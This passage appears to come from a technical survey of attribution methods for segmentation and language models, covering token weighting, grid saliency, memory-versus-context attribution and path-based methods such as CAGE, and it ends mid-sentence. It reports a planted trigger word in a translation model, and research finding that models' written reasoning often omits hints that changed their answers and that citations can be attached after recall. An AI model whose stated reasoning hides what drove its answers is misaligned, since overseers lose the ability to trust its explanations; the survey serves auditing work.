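An unweighted sum of maps counts every pixel or token equally, so large objects dominate. If a bus covers 9,000 pixels and a pedestrian covers 300, the bus accounts for 97% of the terms in the sum. Dividing each object's map by the object's area gives the bus and the pedestrian equal weight, but it also gives that weight to a ten-pixel speck that the model labelled by mistake.

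Filler words have the same effect in text. Suppose an answer has 20 tokens of polite filler and two tokens that state a drug dose. The user's request for a polite tone adds 0.1 to each filler token, and a sentence in the source text adds 0.8 to each dose token. The model gave the filler tokens a probability of 0.9 and the dose tokens 0.5. Only values in the same row are comparable:

| Weight of each output token | Request for politeness | Sentence with the dose |
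|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Its probability | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| One divided by the length of its phrase | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Its probability times its total attribution from the prompt | 0.18 | 0.64 |

With equal weights, the request for politeness appears to matter most. Weighting by probability increases the imbalance because models usually give filler high probability. The other two weightings rank the dose as most important.

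The last row is a simplified version of the weighting in Shen (2025), *GLIMPSE*, a method for models that answer questions about images in free text. It makes one map per generated token from attention weights and their positive gradients, then averages the maps. For the image map, token $t$ has the weight

$$\beta_t = \frac{p_t\, a_t}{\sum_k p_k\, a_k}$$

where $p_t$ is the token's probability and $a_t$ is its average relevance to the words of the prompt. The map over the prompt uses relevance to the image instead.

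Shen compared the image maps with heatmaps of where people looked when they answered the same questions. Each map's score was its average value where people looked most, in standard deviations above the map's mean. *GLIMPSE* scored 1.01, and the best earlier method, which averages its token maps equally, scored 0.59. Removing the probability weights lowered *GLIMPSE*'s score to 0.80, and removing both kinds of weight lowered it to 0.78. Weighting the tokens therefore accounts for roughly half of the lead. The rest comes from other parts of the method, especially the extra weight it gives to later layers.

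These comparisons only test how well the maps agree with human attention. Shen also ran deletion and insertion tests, in which the complete method did better than the earlier ones, but did not repeat them without the token weights. It is therefore unclear whether the weights make the maps more accurate about the model or only more similar to human attention.

Weighting by probability can also hide what an auditor is looking for. In one of Shen's examples, a model described several dishes on a table and wrongly mentioned noodles. The "noodles" token had a low probability, so its map contributed little to the combined map. Shen considers this an advantage, which is reasonable for a summary of the whole answer, but someone investigating the mistake would need to see the map for "noodles" alone.

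Shen treats function words such as "is" and "of" more cautiously. When *GLIMPSE* displays how relevant each word of the answer is, it can transfer weight from function words to the content words they are linked to. It skips this step for the combined image map, because function words can strongly affect the prediction of later words and often have clear maps of their own.

Research on training data attribution provides stronger evidence that averaging all parts equally can hide the important ones. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, fine-tuned a language model on invented facts and tested whether gradient methods could find the documents it had learned each fact from. These methods score a training document by averaging over its tokens, but only a few tokens contain the fact. The usual log-probability target also multiplies the gradient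 of a token predicted with probability $p$ by $1-p$, which shrinks the gradient for confident predictions, as it does for confident pixels in a segmentation map. Using log-odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, removes that factor.

In one experiment with 50 relevant documents per fact, a simple gradient method found 1% of them. Keeping only each document's ten highest-scoring tokens raised this to 30%, using log-odds raised it to 35%, and doing both raised it to 100%. The experiment traces facts to training documents, not to a prompt, so the percentages don't carry over to input attribution. But averaging dilutes a decisive token there too, because one token in a 200-token average has a weight of only 0.5%.

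Adding up the evidence from every token works better when that evidence is weak but spread out. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) traces a response to one of several organisations that trained a model together. The differences between organisations are small at most tokens but become clear over the whole response, and the method identified the right source 98.6% of the time in tests with planted responses. It converts the sums into shares with a softmax, so the shares depend on the length of the response. With two organisations, a steady lead of 0.05 per token gives the leader a share of 62% after 10 tokens and 99% after 100. The shares are therefore useful for ranking the organisations, but they don't measure how much each one contributed.

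### Keeping the parts separate

These choices matter less if the analyst doesn't reduce the output to one map. For detectors, Padmanabhan and colleagues draw the explanations of all detected objects on a single image, for example as contours or polygons, and colour each one to match its object's bounding box. This works for a handful of objects, but a paragraph has too many words to show this way.

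SOCRAT, the method of Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, instead looks for groups of input and output tokens that belong together. It has three steps:

1. A separate network produces variations of the input sentence, and the model under study processes each one.
2. For each original output token, a logistic regression predicts whether the token still appears, given which original input tokens are present. The coefficients become the weights of links between input and output tokens, and each has an estimate of its uncertainty.
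3. An optimisation program splits the tokens into groups so that the links it has to cut have as little total weight as possible, allowing for the uncertainty.

Suppose "dog" has a link of 5 to "chien" and 1 to "noir", and "black" has a link of 4 to "noir" and 0.5 to "chien". Grouping "dog" with "chien" and "black" with "noir" cuts links totaling 1.5, while the opposite pairing cuts links totaling 9. SOCRAT uses the first grouping and returns two small explanations.

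Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola first tested SOCRAT on a pronunciation dictionary, where the links between letters and sounds are known. Its error rate was about ten percentage points higher than that of a specialised alignment system trained on the whole dictionary. They then planted a false association in a translation system by adding "However" to the English side of about 6,000 sentence pairs with informal French. For a new sentence beginning with "However", SOCRAT linked that word strongly to the informal "tu", and removing "However" made the translation formal. A single map for the whole sentence could easily have hidden this link, since it would not show which French words "However" affected.

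Grouping can also hide links between tokens, because each token belongs to exactly one group. An instruction that affects the entire answer is grouped with only one part of it, and the explanation omits its links to the other parts. SOCRAT also ranks groups by how little they are connected to the rest, so a group with weak links everywhere, even inside it, can come first. The full table of links should therefore stay available. The regressions are based on whether exact tokens reappear in new outputs, so a paraphrase also counts as a loss of the original tokens.

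### From single predictions to a whole model

*Aggregated Attributions for Explanatory Analysis of 3D Segmentation Models* (Chrabaszcz, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) uses Agg²Exp, which combines attributions twice, to answer questions about a model's general behavior, such as whether it relies on the heart to find nearby blood vessels. The paper studies a model that labels 16 structures and the background in 3D chest scans. A scan with 512 voxels on each side yields more than two billion attributions, one per voxel for each of the 17 classes.

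The target score for class $a$ is the sum of its logits over the predicted region. Agg²Exp then calculates how much of the absolute attribution $|e_a(v)|$ falls on the voxels $v$ of each region $R_b$:

$$E_{ab} = \frac{\sum_{v \in R_b} |e_a(v)|}{\sum_v |e_a(v)|}$$

This reduces each scan to a 17-by-17 table, and the average of the tables over many scans describes the model as a whole. The regions can also come from outside the model's own labels. Chrabaszcz and colleagues also used outlines of diseased lung tissue.

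Most of the attribution for the ribs fell on the ribs themselves, while much of the attribution for the pulmonary vein fell on the heart and lungs. The model relied on surroundings least for the trachea and thyroid gland, and almost entirely for the lungs.

The formula doesn't correct for region size. If attribution were spread evenly, a region filling 30% of the scan would receive 30% of the attribution, so some of the lungs' share in the pulmonary vein's explanation may reflect their volume. Size can't explain the result for the lungs themselves, since they are large and still received little attribution. Absolute values also don't show whether the heart raises or lowers the vein's score, although Agg²Exp can add up positive and negative attributions separately.

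An average over scans can hide unusual patients, so Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained an outlier detector on the tables from the training scans and applied it to 127 scans from another source. For the lower lobe of the right lung, the most unusual cases had severe changes in or near that lung. On a separate test set of 32 scans, the outlier scores correlated significantly with segmentation accuracy for 8 of the 17 classes. The tables can therefore help select scans to check, even without a correct segmentation to compare with. But the underlying attributions, which came from averaged noisy gradients, had a correlation of only about 0.3 with the measured effect of removing voxels. Combining them over more scans doesn't remove systematic errors.

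### Segments of a reasoning trace

Reasoning models write a long text, or trace, before they answer. Wang and colleagues wanted to know which parts of a trace contribute to a correct answer, so that they could train other models on those parts only. They used Integrated Gradients to explain the answer, with the tokens of the trace as inputs, and cut the trace into segments at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". A segment of $N$ tokens has the strength

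$$\text{strength} = \frac{\sum_n |a_n|}{\sqrt{N}}$$

Dividing the sum of a segment's attributions by the square root of its token count is a compromise between a sum, which favours long segments, and a mean, which favours short ones. A segment of 100 tokens with attributions of 0.1 each has a sum of 10 and a mean of 0.1, while one of 4 tokens with 0.4 each has a sum of 1.6 and a mean of 0.4. With the square root, their strengths are 1.0 and 0.8. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) uses plain means for pairs of sentences, so one decisive word counts for less in a longer sentence.

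Wang and colleagues found that 30 to 40% of segments held 80% of the total strength. They kept the strongest segments and then removed those with a consistency above 0.8, on the grounds that useful reasoning mixes support for the answer with correction. In training, the model still read the whole trace but learned to predict only the selected tokens. These are the results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, averaged over six test sets:

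| Training text | Accuracy, most likely tokens | Accuracy, sampled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Random segments | 45.1% | 50.8% |
| Tokens with the highest signed attribution | 45.2% | 50.3% |
| Tokens with the highest absolute attribution | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Strongest segments | 46.9% | 51.4% |
| Strongest segments with mixed signs | 46.9% | 51.7% |
| Trace with the other segments deleted | 43.9% | 49.2% |

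Selecting whole segments worked slightly better than selecting single tokens, probably because it keeps connected reasoning together. The consistency filter hardly changed accuracy but shortened the answers. With the most likely tokens, they were 18% shorter than after training on whole traces. Deleting the unselected segments lowered accuracy, so a low strength doesn't mean a segment is dispensable.

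The segment scores lose the sign of each contribution and the position of the decisive tokens. The consistency filter also tends to remove short segments regardless of their content, because a one-token segment always has a consistency of 1, whereas 100 tokens with equal attributions and random signs average about 0.08. The filter would be a poor choice for an audit because it can remove a passage in which every word supports the answer, and an auditor may be looking for such a passage.

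The results also depend on where the segments begin and end. With a broader list of transition words, which included "But" and "Hmm" on their own, the average trace had 33.5 segments instead of 22.5. Accuracy with the most likely tokens rose from 46.9% to 51.5%, while accuracy with sampled tokens barely changed. The 4.6-point rise was more than twice the original gain from selecting segments.

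## When an explanation only repeats the output

A heatmap for a segmented bus usually highlights the bus, which the model has already outlined, so the heatmap adds little. Dreyer and colleagues observe that attribution maps for segmentation models and detectors typically resemble the predicted mask or box. In *MiSuRe is all you need to explain your image segmentation*, Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean (2024) suggest that segmentation may have attracted less explanation research than classification because people assume that the segmented objects are themselves the explanation.

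A map can match the mask because the model relies on the object's own pixels, or because the method returns the mask whatever the model relies on, as Grad-CAM does at the last layer of the polyp network described earlier. Sakib and colleagues note that researchers almost always judge segmentation maps by how plausible they look. This test can't distinguish the two cases, because a copy of a good mask always looks plausible.

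### Grid saliency

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues (2019), in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*, proposed an early solution. Their method, grid saliency, looks for the smallest part of the image that preserves the prediction in the request region. It uses a mask $M$ with values from 0 (hidden) to 1 (visible), and fills the hidden parts of image $x$ from an uninformative image $a$, such as a single colour:

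$$p(x, M) = x \odot M + a \odot (1 - M)$$

With $R$ as the request region and $f_j$ as the chosen class's score at output pixel $j$, the method searches for the mask that minimises

$$\lambda \sum_i M_i + \frac{1}{|R|} \sum_{j \in R} \max\big(0,\; f_j(x) - f_j(p(x, M))\big)$$

The first term penalizes every visible part of the image. The second is the average fall in the score inside the request region. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, a cell of the mask is worth keeping only if hiding it would lower the score by more than 0.05. A wheel that fills two cells and adds 0.3 to the "rider" score stays visible, while a patch of sky that fills one cell and adds 0.02 is hidden. The mask is coarse, 16 by 32 cells for street scenes, because a fine mask can preserve the score by exploiting quirks of the network.

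This search can still return the object, which often contains the best evidence. Hoyer and colleagues therefore added a variant that keeps the object visible and searches only its surroundings:

$$p_{\text{context}}(x, R, M) = x \odot M + p(x, R) \odot (1 - M)$$

Here $p(x, R)$ is the image with the object unchanged and everything outside it hidden. If the model recognises the object just as confidently without its surroundings, the map is empty.

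An empty map is informative, but it doesn't prove that the model ignores the surroundings. Hiding everything around an object leaves a cut-out on a plain background, which may be easier to segment than the object in the original photograph. The map also leaves out surroundings that lower the score for the class, because the second term does not penalise the rise in the score when they are hidden.

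### Digits with planted backgrounds

Hoyer and colleagues tested the variant on images with a bias they had planted. Each 64-by-64-pixel image showed a handwritten digit in front of two background textures, one in the upper half and one in the lower. In the strongly biased sets, a certain texture appeared if and only if a certain digit did. In the weakly biased sets, the texture always appeared with that digit but sometimes also appeared behind other digits.

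The first experiment showed that a U-Net trained on these images had learned the bias. On unbiased test images, it segmented the affected digit worse than a network trained without the bias. Sometimes it also segmented a similar-looking digit worse. For example, a texture paired with 9 also made the network worse at segmenting 4.

The localisation score measured what share of the heat outside the digit fell on the half with the planted texture. An evenly spread map scores 0.5. Grid saliency scored above 0.9 for both strong and weak biases, while plain gradients, gradients averaged over noisy copies and Integrated Gradients scored close to 0.5. A second test used the average heat on the surroundings to detect whether there was a bias. Integrated Gradients did about as well as grid saliency for the biased digits, but it also gave high values for digits without a planted bias.

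This is good evidence that grid saliency can find a large, decisive cue in the background, but the comparison was somewhat unfair to the gradient methods. Grid saliency searched the surroundings with the digit held fixed, whereas the researchers computed the gradient maps for the whole image and then cut out the digit. Their version of Integrated Gradients also took absolute values and did not multiply by each pixel's distance from the baseline, so it did not satisfy completeness. In addition, a texture that fills half the image suits their 4-by-4 mask, but a real bias may cover a much smaller area.

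### Riders, pedestrians and bicycles

For real images, Hoyer and colleagues used a DeepLabv3+ segmentation model and 500 street scenes from Cityscapes, a standard driving dataset. They added up the heat around each object by the true class of the pixels. They also counted the classes in a band around each object to see what was merely nearby. For riders, the band contained a lot of road, vegetation and buildings, while the heat shifted mainly to bicycles.

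They then compared correct predictions with errors:

| True class | Model's label | Heat on bicycles | Heat on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

The bicycle's share fell from 22% to 10% when the model labelled a rider as "person", and rose from 3% to 18% when it labelled a pedestrian as "rider". This suggests that the model uses a nearby bicycle to tell riders from pedestrians. However, the rows describe different sets of people. If parked cars tended to hide the mislabelled riders' bicycles, the bicycle's share would fall simply because there was less of it to highlight. A comparison with a surrounding band would have helped to rule this out, but the error statistics don't include one.

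Changing a single image gives more direct evidence. In one photograph, a model labelled a cow as "horse", and grid saliency highlighted the road under the cow. When Hoyer and colleagues hid the surroundings, the model labelled the cow correctly. The surroundings therefore caused this error, though one photograph can't show how common such errors are.

The method can also compare parts of the same object. In another scene, the model labelled a pedestrian's arms, head and shoulders as "rider" and the rest of the body as "person". The map for the upper part highlighted the arms and the handles of a pushchair, while the map for the rest did not. Hoyer and colleagues suggest that the arm pose, and perhaps the handles' similarity to a bicycle's, misled the model. D-RISE maps likewise showed that detectors use evidence outside the bounding box, such as ski poles for skis.

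### Maps that stay inside the object

A map that lies entirely inside the mask can still be informative if it leaves out much of the object. MiSuRe, a method by Hasany, Mériaudeau and Petitjean, can hide parts of the object as well as its surroundings. It starts with only the predicted object visible and widens the visible area until the model's new mask has a Dice score above 0.9 with the original mask. It then removes as much of that area as it can while trying to preserve the prediction.

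| Images | Model | Area kept, as a multiple of the object's area | Dice with the original prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | DeepLabv3 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Artificial scenes with clothing items | U-Net | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Abdominal CT scans | U-Net | 11.4 | 0.80 |

In the photographs, about a fifth of the object's area was enough to recover most of the prediction. For one train, the map highlighted the outline and almost nothing inside it. In the CT scans, the model needed more than 11 times the organ's area. Hasany and colleagues suggest that organs often resemble the tissue around them, so the model needs more of the surroundings to find their edges.

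These ratios also depend on the search. When the researchers lowered its learning rate, which controls the size of each step, from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio for photographs rose from 0.22 to 2.57 and Dice fell to 0.74. The search at the higher rate had found a smaller area that worked better. The search may also exaggerate the importance of outlines, because it starts from a cut-out whose edge follows the predicted mask.

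### The self-attribution fallacy

Language models have a similar problem when the prefix is eligible for attribution. The explanation of a generated word may then consist largely of other generated words. In Nguyen's experiment with answers of up to 16 tokens, the prefix's 29% exceeded the share of the user's question:

| Part of the input | Share |
|---|---|
| Template tokens, which mark the start of the text and of each turn | 36% |
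| Prefix | 29% |
| User's question | 25% |
| System prompt, the standing instructions | 10% |

Much of the template's share went to the marker at the start of the text. Language models often direct attention to this marker even though it has no content. Excluding the template tokens, the prefix received 45% of the attribution and the question 39%, even though the prefix averaged fewer than eight tokens. The prefix's share may well be larger in longer answers, since the prefix grows while the prompt stays the same.

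The prefix's large share of the attribution is correct if the question is what made the next token likely. Nguyen's self-attribution fallacy is to use the same map to explain how the prompt influenced the answer, and to conclude from that share that the prompt did not matter.

Nguyen's example is a summary containing a fact that isn't in the source document. An engineer runs an attribution method on the invented fact and finds that most of the attribution falls on the words just before it. The engineer concludes that the document played no part and that the model's own earlier words led to the error.

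An attribution map may give most of the credit for a generated word to the words before it in the output, even when the source document explains why the model chose that word. Suppose the document says that staff numbers rose by 12%, and the summary says "Profits rose by 12%". The words "Profits rose by" make a percentage likely, so they may receive most of the attribution for "12". But the sentence about staff may explain why the model wrote 12 rather than another number. To test this, an engineer can hold "Profits rose by" fixed and attribute "12" only to words in the document. The two explanations suggest different remedies, since one points to how the model generates text and the other to a particular passage in the document.

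The prompt's share of the total attribution is also a poor measure of how much the prompt matters. If the prompt adds 2 to a token's log-probability and the prefix adds 1, the prompt's share is 67%. If the prompt also adds 2 to a later token but the prefix adds 8, the prompt's share falls to 20%, even though its contribution is the same.

Deleting the prefix from a finished map doesn't solve the problem, because holding the prefix fixed also reorders the prompt tokens. The correlation was 0.63, and on average only 56% of the five highest-ranked tokens stayed the same. Cutting the digit out of a finished gradient map has the same weakness, because the method computed the remaining values with the digit changing along with everything else.

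Nguyen's percentages may not apply to a long report or a conversation, but the fallacy doesn't depend on them, because it is a mistake about what the map explains.

### How far the comparison holds

Holding a prefix fixed is the same operation as holding an object fixed, and both show what else the model used, given the fixed part. But a bicycle doesn't change the pixels of the person riding it, which come from the camera, whereas the prompt influenced every word of the prefix as the model generated it. Holding the prefix fixed therefore leaves out any influence that the prompt had through earlier words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* keeps prompt tokens and generated tokens as separate sets of inputs at each step to trace this influence.

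A map that highlights a cow's head shows the user which visible evidence the model used. If the map instead highlights the model's own previous sentence, the user still doesn't know why the model wrote it.

Text also has a third possible source, what the model learned in training. A language model can often state a fact correctly without any source text. Training shapes vision models too, and the one that labeled a cow as a horse had presumably learned to associate horses with roads, but a segmentation model can't outline a particular cow without the image.

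Input attribution assigns scores only to parts of the input, so it can't credit knowledge the model learned in training. Integrated Gradients, for example, divides only the difference $f(x) - f(x')$ among the inputs, and learned knowledge can already raise the baseline score $f(x')$. A user who sees weak attribution for a passage therefore can't tell whether the passage is irrelevant or the model had already learned the information in it.

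### When the model already knows the answer

Removing a passage and editing it test different things. In this invented example, a sentence in the source text gives the date of a treaty:

| What happened | Log-probability of the date with the sentence | Without it | Attribution of the sentence | Model's answer if the sentence gives another date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model didn't know the date and read it | −0.1 | −8.0 | 7.9 | New date |
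| The model knew the date but read it anyway | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | New date |
| The model knew the date and relied on memory | −0.1 | −0.3 | 0.2 | Original date |

Removing the sentence gives the same result in the last two cases, although the model used it in only one of them. The model's learned knowledge acts like the redundant text discussed in *One Fact, Many Places* (2026), except that the analyst can't mask learned knowledge.

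Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, fine-tuned three models on cybersecurity texts to teach them the content of some passages, then compared attributions before and after. Each question came with three passages from the training texts and three from texts withheld from training. They tested four attribution methods: ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley.

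The rankings of the passages changed considerably after fine-tuning. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, depending on the model and method. Scores from the three methods that use log-probabilities fell, while those from TokenShapley, which uses the model's internal states, changed only slightly. Fine-tuning on unrelated text might also reorder the passages, so a comparison with a model fine-tuned that way would show how much of the change comes from the new knowledge.

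Trinh and colleagues argue that a faithful method should rank a passage the same way whether or not the model has already learned its content. That seems too strict for methods that measure the effect of the text, because a model's output depends less on text that states a fact it has already learned. Their practical warning is still sound. If a documentation page correctly lists a command as working in an older version of a program, and the model has already learned this, the page may get a low score. A system that discards low-scoring passages would then remove the evidence a reader needs to check the answer.

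They also tried to use the scores to identify which passages the model had learned in training. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Part of the difficulty may be that all six passages were chosen to help answer the same question. They could contain overlapping information, which would lower the removal scores of passages from both groups.

In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) edited the source text instead of removing it. They replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere in the retrieved passages and asked the question again. They attributed the claim to the source text if the model gave the new value, and to memory if it repeated the original. Across six models, memory accounted for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims the test could classify. Within the Qwen2.5 family, the rate rose from 1.2% for the smallest model to 13.3% for the largest.

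Citations did not show which claims came from the model's memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of those claims had a citation. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) and *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) both explain that a model can recall an answer and then attach a document that happens to confirm it. Such a citation correctly supports the statement but doesn't show where the model got it.

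A weakness of the editing test is that a false value can make the model distrust the source text. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory 4.6% of the time when dates were changed by 2 to 5 years, and 16.3% of the time when they were changed by 120 to 200 years. In about a quarter of cases, the largest Qwen model gave the new value but also stated the original and said the source seemed wrong. The test therefore shows whether the model uses the text or its memory when the two disagree. In the original answer they agreed, and the model may have used both.

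Abbas and colleagues checked whether attribution could identify which claims came from memory. They measured how often a method ranked a claim from memory as more suspicious than one from the source text, where guessing would score 0.5. Removing one passage at a time scored between 0.54 and 0.67. The best approach compared the model's token probabilities at the disputed value with and without the source text, and averaged 0.79. But most of its useful signal came from the run without the source text, so it mainly measured what the model knew rather than what it used to produce the claim.

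Even 0.79 is too low for flagging individual claims when few come from memory. Suppose 80 of 1,000 claims come from memory, and a detector catches 70% of those but also flags 30% of the others. It would flag 56 claims correctly and 276 incorrectly.

Reading the model's internal activations appears to work better. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on these activations to recognise whether an answer came from a passage or from the model's memory. In each training example, only one of these sources could supply the answer. If the model could recall a name unaided, they deleted it from the passage, and if it couldn't, they left it in. The best probe scored 0.96 out of 1 on new examples. Classifiers that saw only the wording of the passages scored at most about 0.68, so wording explains some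 of the probe's success but not all.

The probe was less reliable when an unrelated passage happened to contain the answer. The score fell to 0.72 for a linear version and to 0.54, close to chance, for a more complex one. Each language model also needs its own probe, and the result doesn't show which passage the model used.

When the model could have answered from either the passage or memory, the linear probe, which aims to identify the source the model used, classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. This is consistent with the low removal scores for known facts, because removal measures whether the model needed the passage, and a model can read an answer that it could also have recalled. An auditor who finds a low removal score should therefore ask the question again without any source text. If the answer stays the same, the low score isn't evidence that the model ignored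 the passage, and a better test is to make a small, plausible edit to the fact in the passage.

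## Influence that passes through earlier outputs

Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund, and the prompt includes the order date. The model writes "The order is 40 days old" and then "A refund is no longer possible." If an analyst removes the date from the prompt but keeps the first sentence, the second sentence stays almost as likely, because the model can still use the "40 days" in its own output. Holding earlier words fixed avoids the self-attribution fallacy, but here it makes the date look irrelevant, even though the model needed the date to write "40".

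The direct effect of a prompt passage on a later sentence is the change in that sentence's probability when the analyst removes the passage but keeps the words in between. The total effect is the change when the model also regenerates the words in between. The order date has a small direct effect on the refusal and a large total effect.

### A hint that works through the reasoning

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a Stanford professor's opinion about the answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, the reasoning the model wrote before answering left the hint out in at least 80% of cases. To find out whether the hint still worked through the reasoning, they used causal mediation analysis, which pairs the prompt from one run with the reasoning from another. These invented numbers show the probability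 of the hinted answer for each pairing:

| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.25 | 0.70 |

Adding the hint but keeping the old reasoning raises the probability by 0.15, which is the direct effect. Keeping the old prompt but using the new reasoning raises it by 0.45, which is the indirect effect. Changing both raises it by 0.60, which is the total effect. In a real model, the direct and indirect effects may not sum to the total.

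Using mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava found that reasoning can transmit part of a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. In a simpler test, they replaced such reasoning with an ellipsis. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, with a maximum of 60%. The ellipsis test shows only that the answer depended on the reasoning, while the mediation analysis connects that reasoning to the hint. An auditor therefore can't conclude that a hint had no effect on the reasoning just because the reasoning doesn't mention it.

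### Adding up every path

Mediation analysis treats the reasoning as one block. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Chase Walker and Rickard Ewetz introduced CAGE, a method that estimates how influence passes from each part of the prompt through each generated token, without generating new text.

CAGE starts with a table $T$ that has one row for each generated token and one column for each token before it, whether from the prompt or from the model. Any attribution method can fill the table. CAGE then sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum:

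$$A_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\,T_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\,T_{ik})}$$

Suppose a prompt has two tokens, $p_1$ and $p_2$, and the model generates $g_1$ and then $g_2$. After this step, the table looks like this:

| | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_1$ | 0.8 | 0.2 | – |
| $g_2$ | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

By direct effects alone, $p_1$ and $p_2$ matter equally for $g_2$. But $g_2$ draws 0.8 of its influence from $g_1$, which in turn draws mostly on $p_1$. Multiplying along each path and adding up the results gives

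$$p_1:\; 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.74 \qquad\qquad p_2:\; 0.1 + 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.26$$

For longer texts, the matrix product $A^2$ contains all paths with two steps, $A^3$ all paths with three, and so on. Here $A$ has a row of zeros for each prompt token, which makes it square. The total influence is

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The series ends after finitely many terms because a token can only influence later ones, so no path can loop.

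The result also gives the probabilities of where a random walk ends. The walk starts at $g_2$, steps back to an earlier token with the probabilities in the current token's row, and continues until it reaches the prompt. It ends at $p_1$ 74% of the time. Since every walk ends in the prompt, the prompt tokens' shares always add up to 1.

### How much the paths improve the ranking

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with what they call row attribution, which adds up direct effects and discards any credit given to generated text. They treated each sentence as one unit and tested five ways of filling the table on three datasets. In Facts, the model lists three of the nine facts in its prompt. Math contains word problems with irrelevant sentences inserted, and MorehopQA contains questions that require several facts from a longer text.

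Their deletion test tracks the probability of the original output. This table shows the area under the resulting curve, where lower is better, when they filled the influence table by removing one sentence at a time. The first number is for row attribution and the second is for CAGE.

| Model | MorehopQA | Facts | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.281 → 0.252 | 0.244 → 0.213 | 0.289 → 0.213 |
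| Llama 3 8B | 0.341 → 0.307 | 0.245 → 0.227 | 0.285 → 0.221 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.218 → 0.188 | 0.177 → 0.151 | 0.238 → 0.184 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.305 → 0.230 | 0.207 → 0.159 | 0.195 → 0.154 |

CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons in two versions of this test, improving scores by an average of 16% on Math and 11% on the other two datasets. The gains were often smaller with Integrated Gradients. On Facts with Qwen 3 4B, for example, the score improved only from 0.244 to 0.241.

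A second test on Math measured coverage, the fraction of the problem's original sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. CAGE scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, and coverage rose by 40% on average. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a map can score well just by spreading credit evenly. In the published example, irrelevant sentences alternate with original ones. If three original sentences have two irrelevant ones between them, a map that scores all five equally gives each 20% of the credit. The accepted range is 17% to 50%, so this map has perfect coverage even though it doesn't separate original sentences from irrelevant ones. CAGE tends to spread credit over more sentences, which may account for part of its gain.

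### What CAGE assumes

Clipping discards all negative influence. If the prompt says that the customer has a premium account, and this makes the refusal less likely, CAGE gives that passage no credit through this link. Walker and Ewetz clip because negative values can flip signs and cancel or grow out of control as they pass through the graph, but their deletion results give little support for it. On 100 MorehopQA questions with Qwen 3 8B, CAGE scored 0.186 with sentence removal, where lower is better. It scored 0.212 without dividing each row by its sum, and 0.214 without clipping either, so nearly all of the benefit came from the division. When they filled the table with attention weights multiplied by Integrated Gradients, the score was slightly better without the division (0.346) than with it (0.351).

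DeltaTrace, described earlier, keeps the signs. On Qwen3-8B, Liang and colleagues report that it had the lowest deletion scores among seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks. On MoreHopQA it scored 0.070, compared with 0.128 for FlashTrace, a method that follows importance back through generated tokens for a limited number of steps. DeltaTrace holds the response fixed, so it doesn't measure influence through changed words. It can still do well because the test scores the whole response, including its early sentences. In the refund example, the order date would get credit for its influence on "40 days" when that phrase is scored. Tracing paths between sentences is therefore often unnecessary for explaining a complete response, but it is needed to explain the conclusion alone.

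CAGE also assumes that influence is linear, so that shares multiply along a path. This can misassign credit when an intermediate sentence contains several facts. Suppose a model reads two emails and writes "The meeting is on Tuesday in Paris", taking the day from one email and the city from the other. It then writes "You need a flight to Paris." The second sentence depends on the first only for the city. CAGE passes credit back to both emails according to how much each influenced the whole first sentence, so the email about the day also gets credit for the sentence about the flight.

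Working with single tokens reduces this problem but makes the paths harder to read. *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) reports that the highest attributions in reasoning traces often fall on whitespace, punctuation and words from the question rather than on words such as "Analyze" or "answer". In one example with a Gemma model, intervening at such a filler token moved the output towards the predicted alternative. A path that runs through a line break can therefore reflect real influence, even though readers can't follow it as an argument.

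Third, CAGE assumes that all credit ends in the prompt. It normalises raw scores, so 4 and 1 become shares of 0.8 and 0.2, and so do 0.004 and 0.001. Even if the model recalled $g_1$ from training and hardly used the prompt, CAGE still attributes it entirely to $p_1$ and $p_2$. Suppose half of the support for $g_1$ came from learned knowledge, with 0.4 from $p_1$ and 0.1 from $p_2$. The shares for $g_2$ would then be 0.42 for $p_1$, 0.18 for $p_2$ and 0.40 for learned knowledge. CAGE has no column for learned knowledge, so an analyst should check the size of the raw scores before trusting the shares.

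### Removing a sentence or writing a new one

An analyst can also skip the multiplication of shares and intervene in the trace itself. AttriCoT, from Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, divides the prompt and the response into units, usually sentences or reasoning steps. It removes units, re-scores the remaining text, and fits a linear causal model for each generated unit $y_t$:

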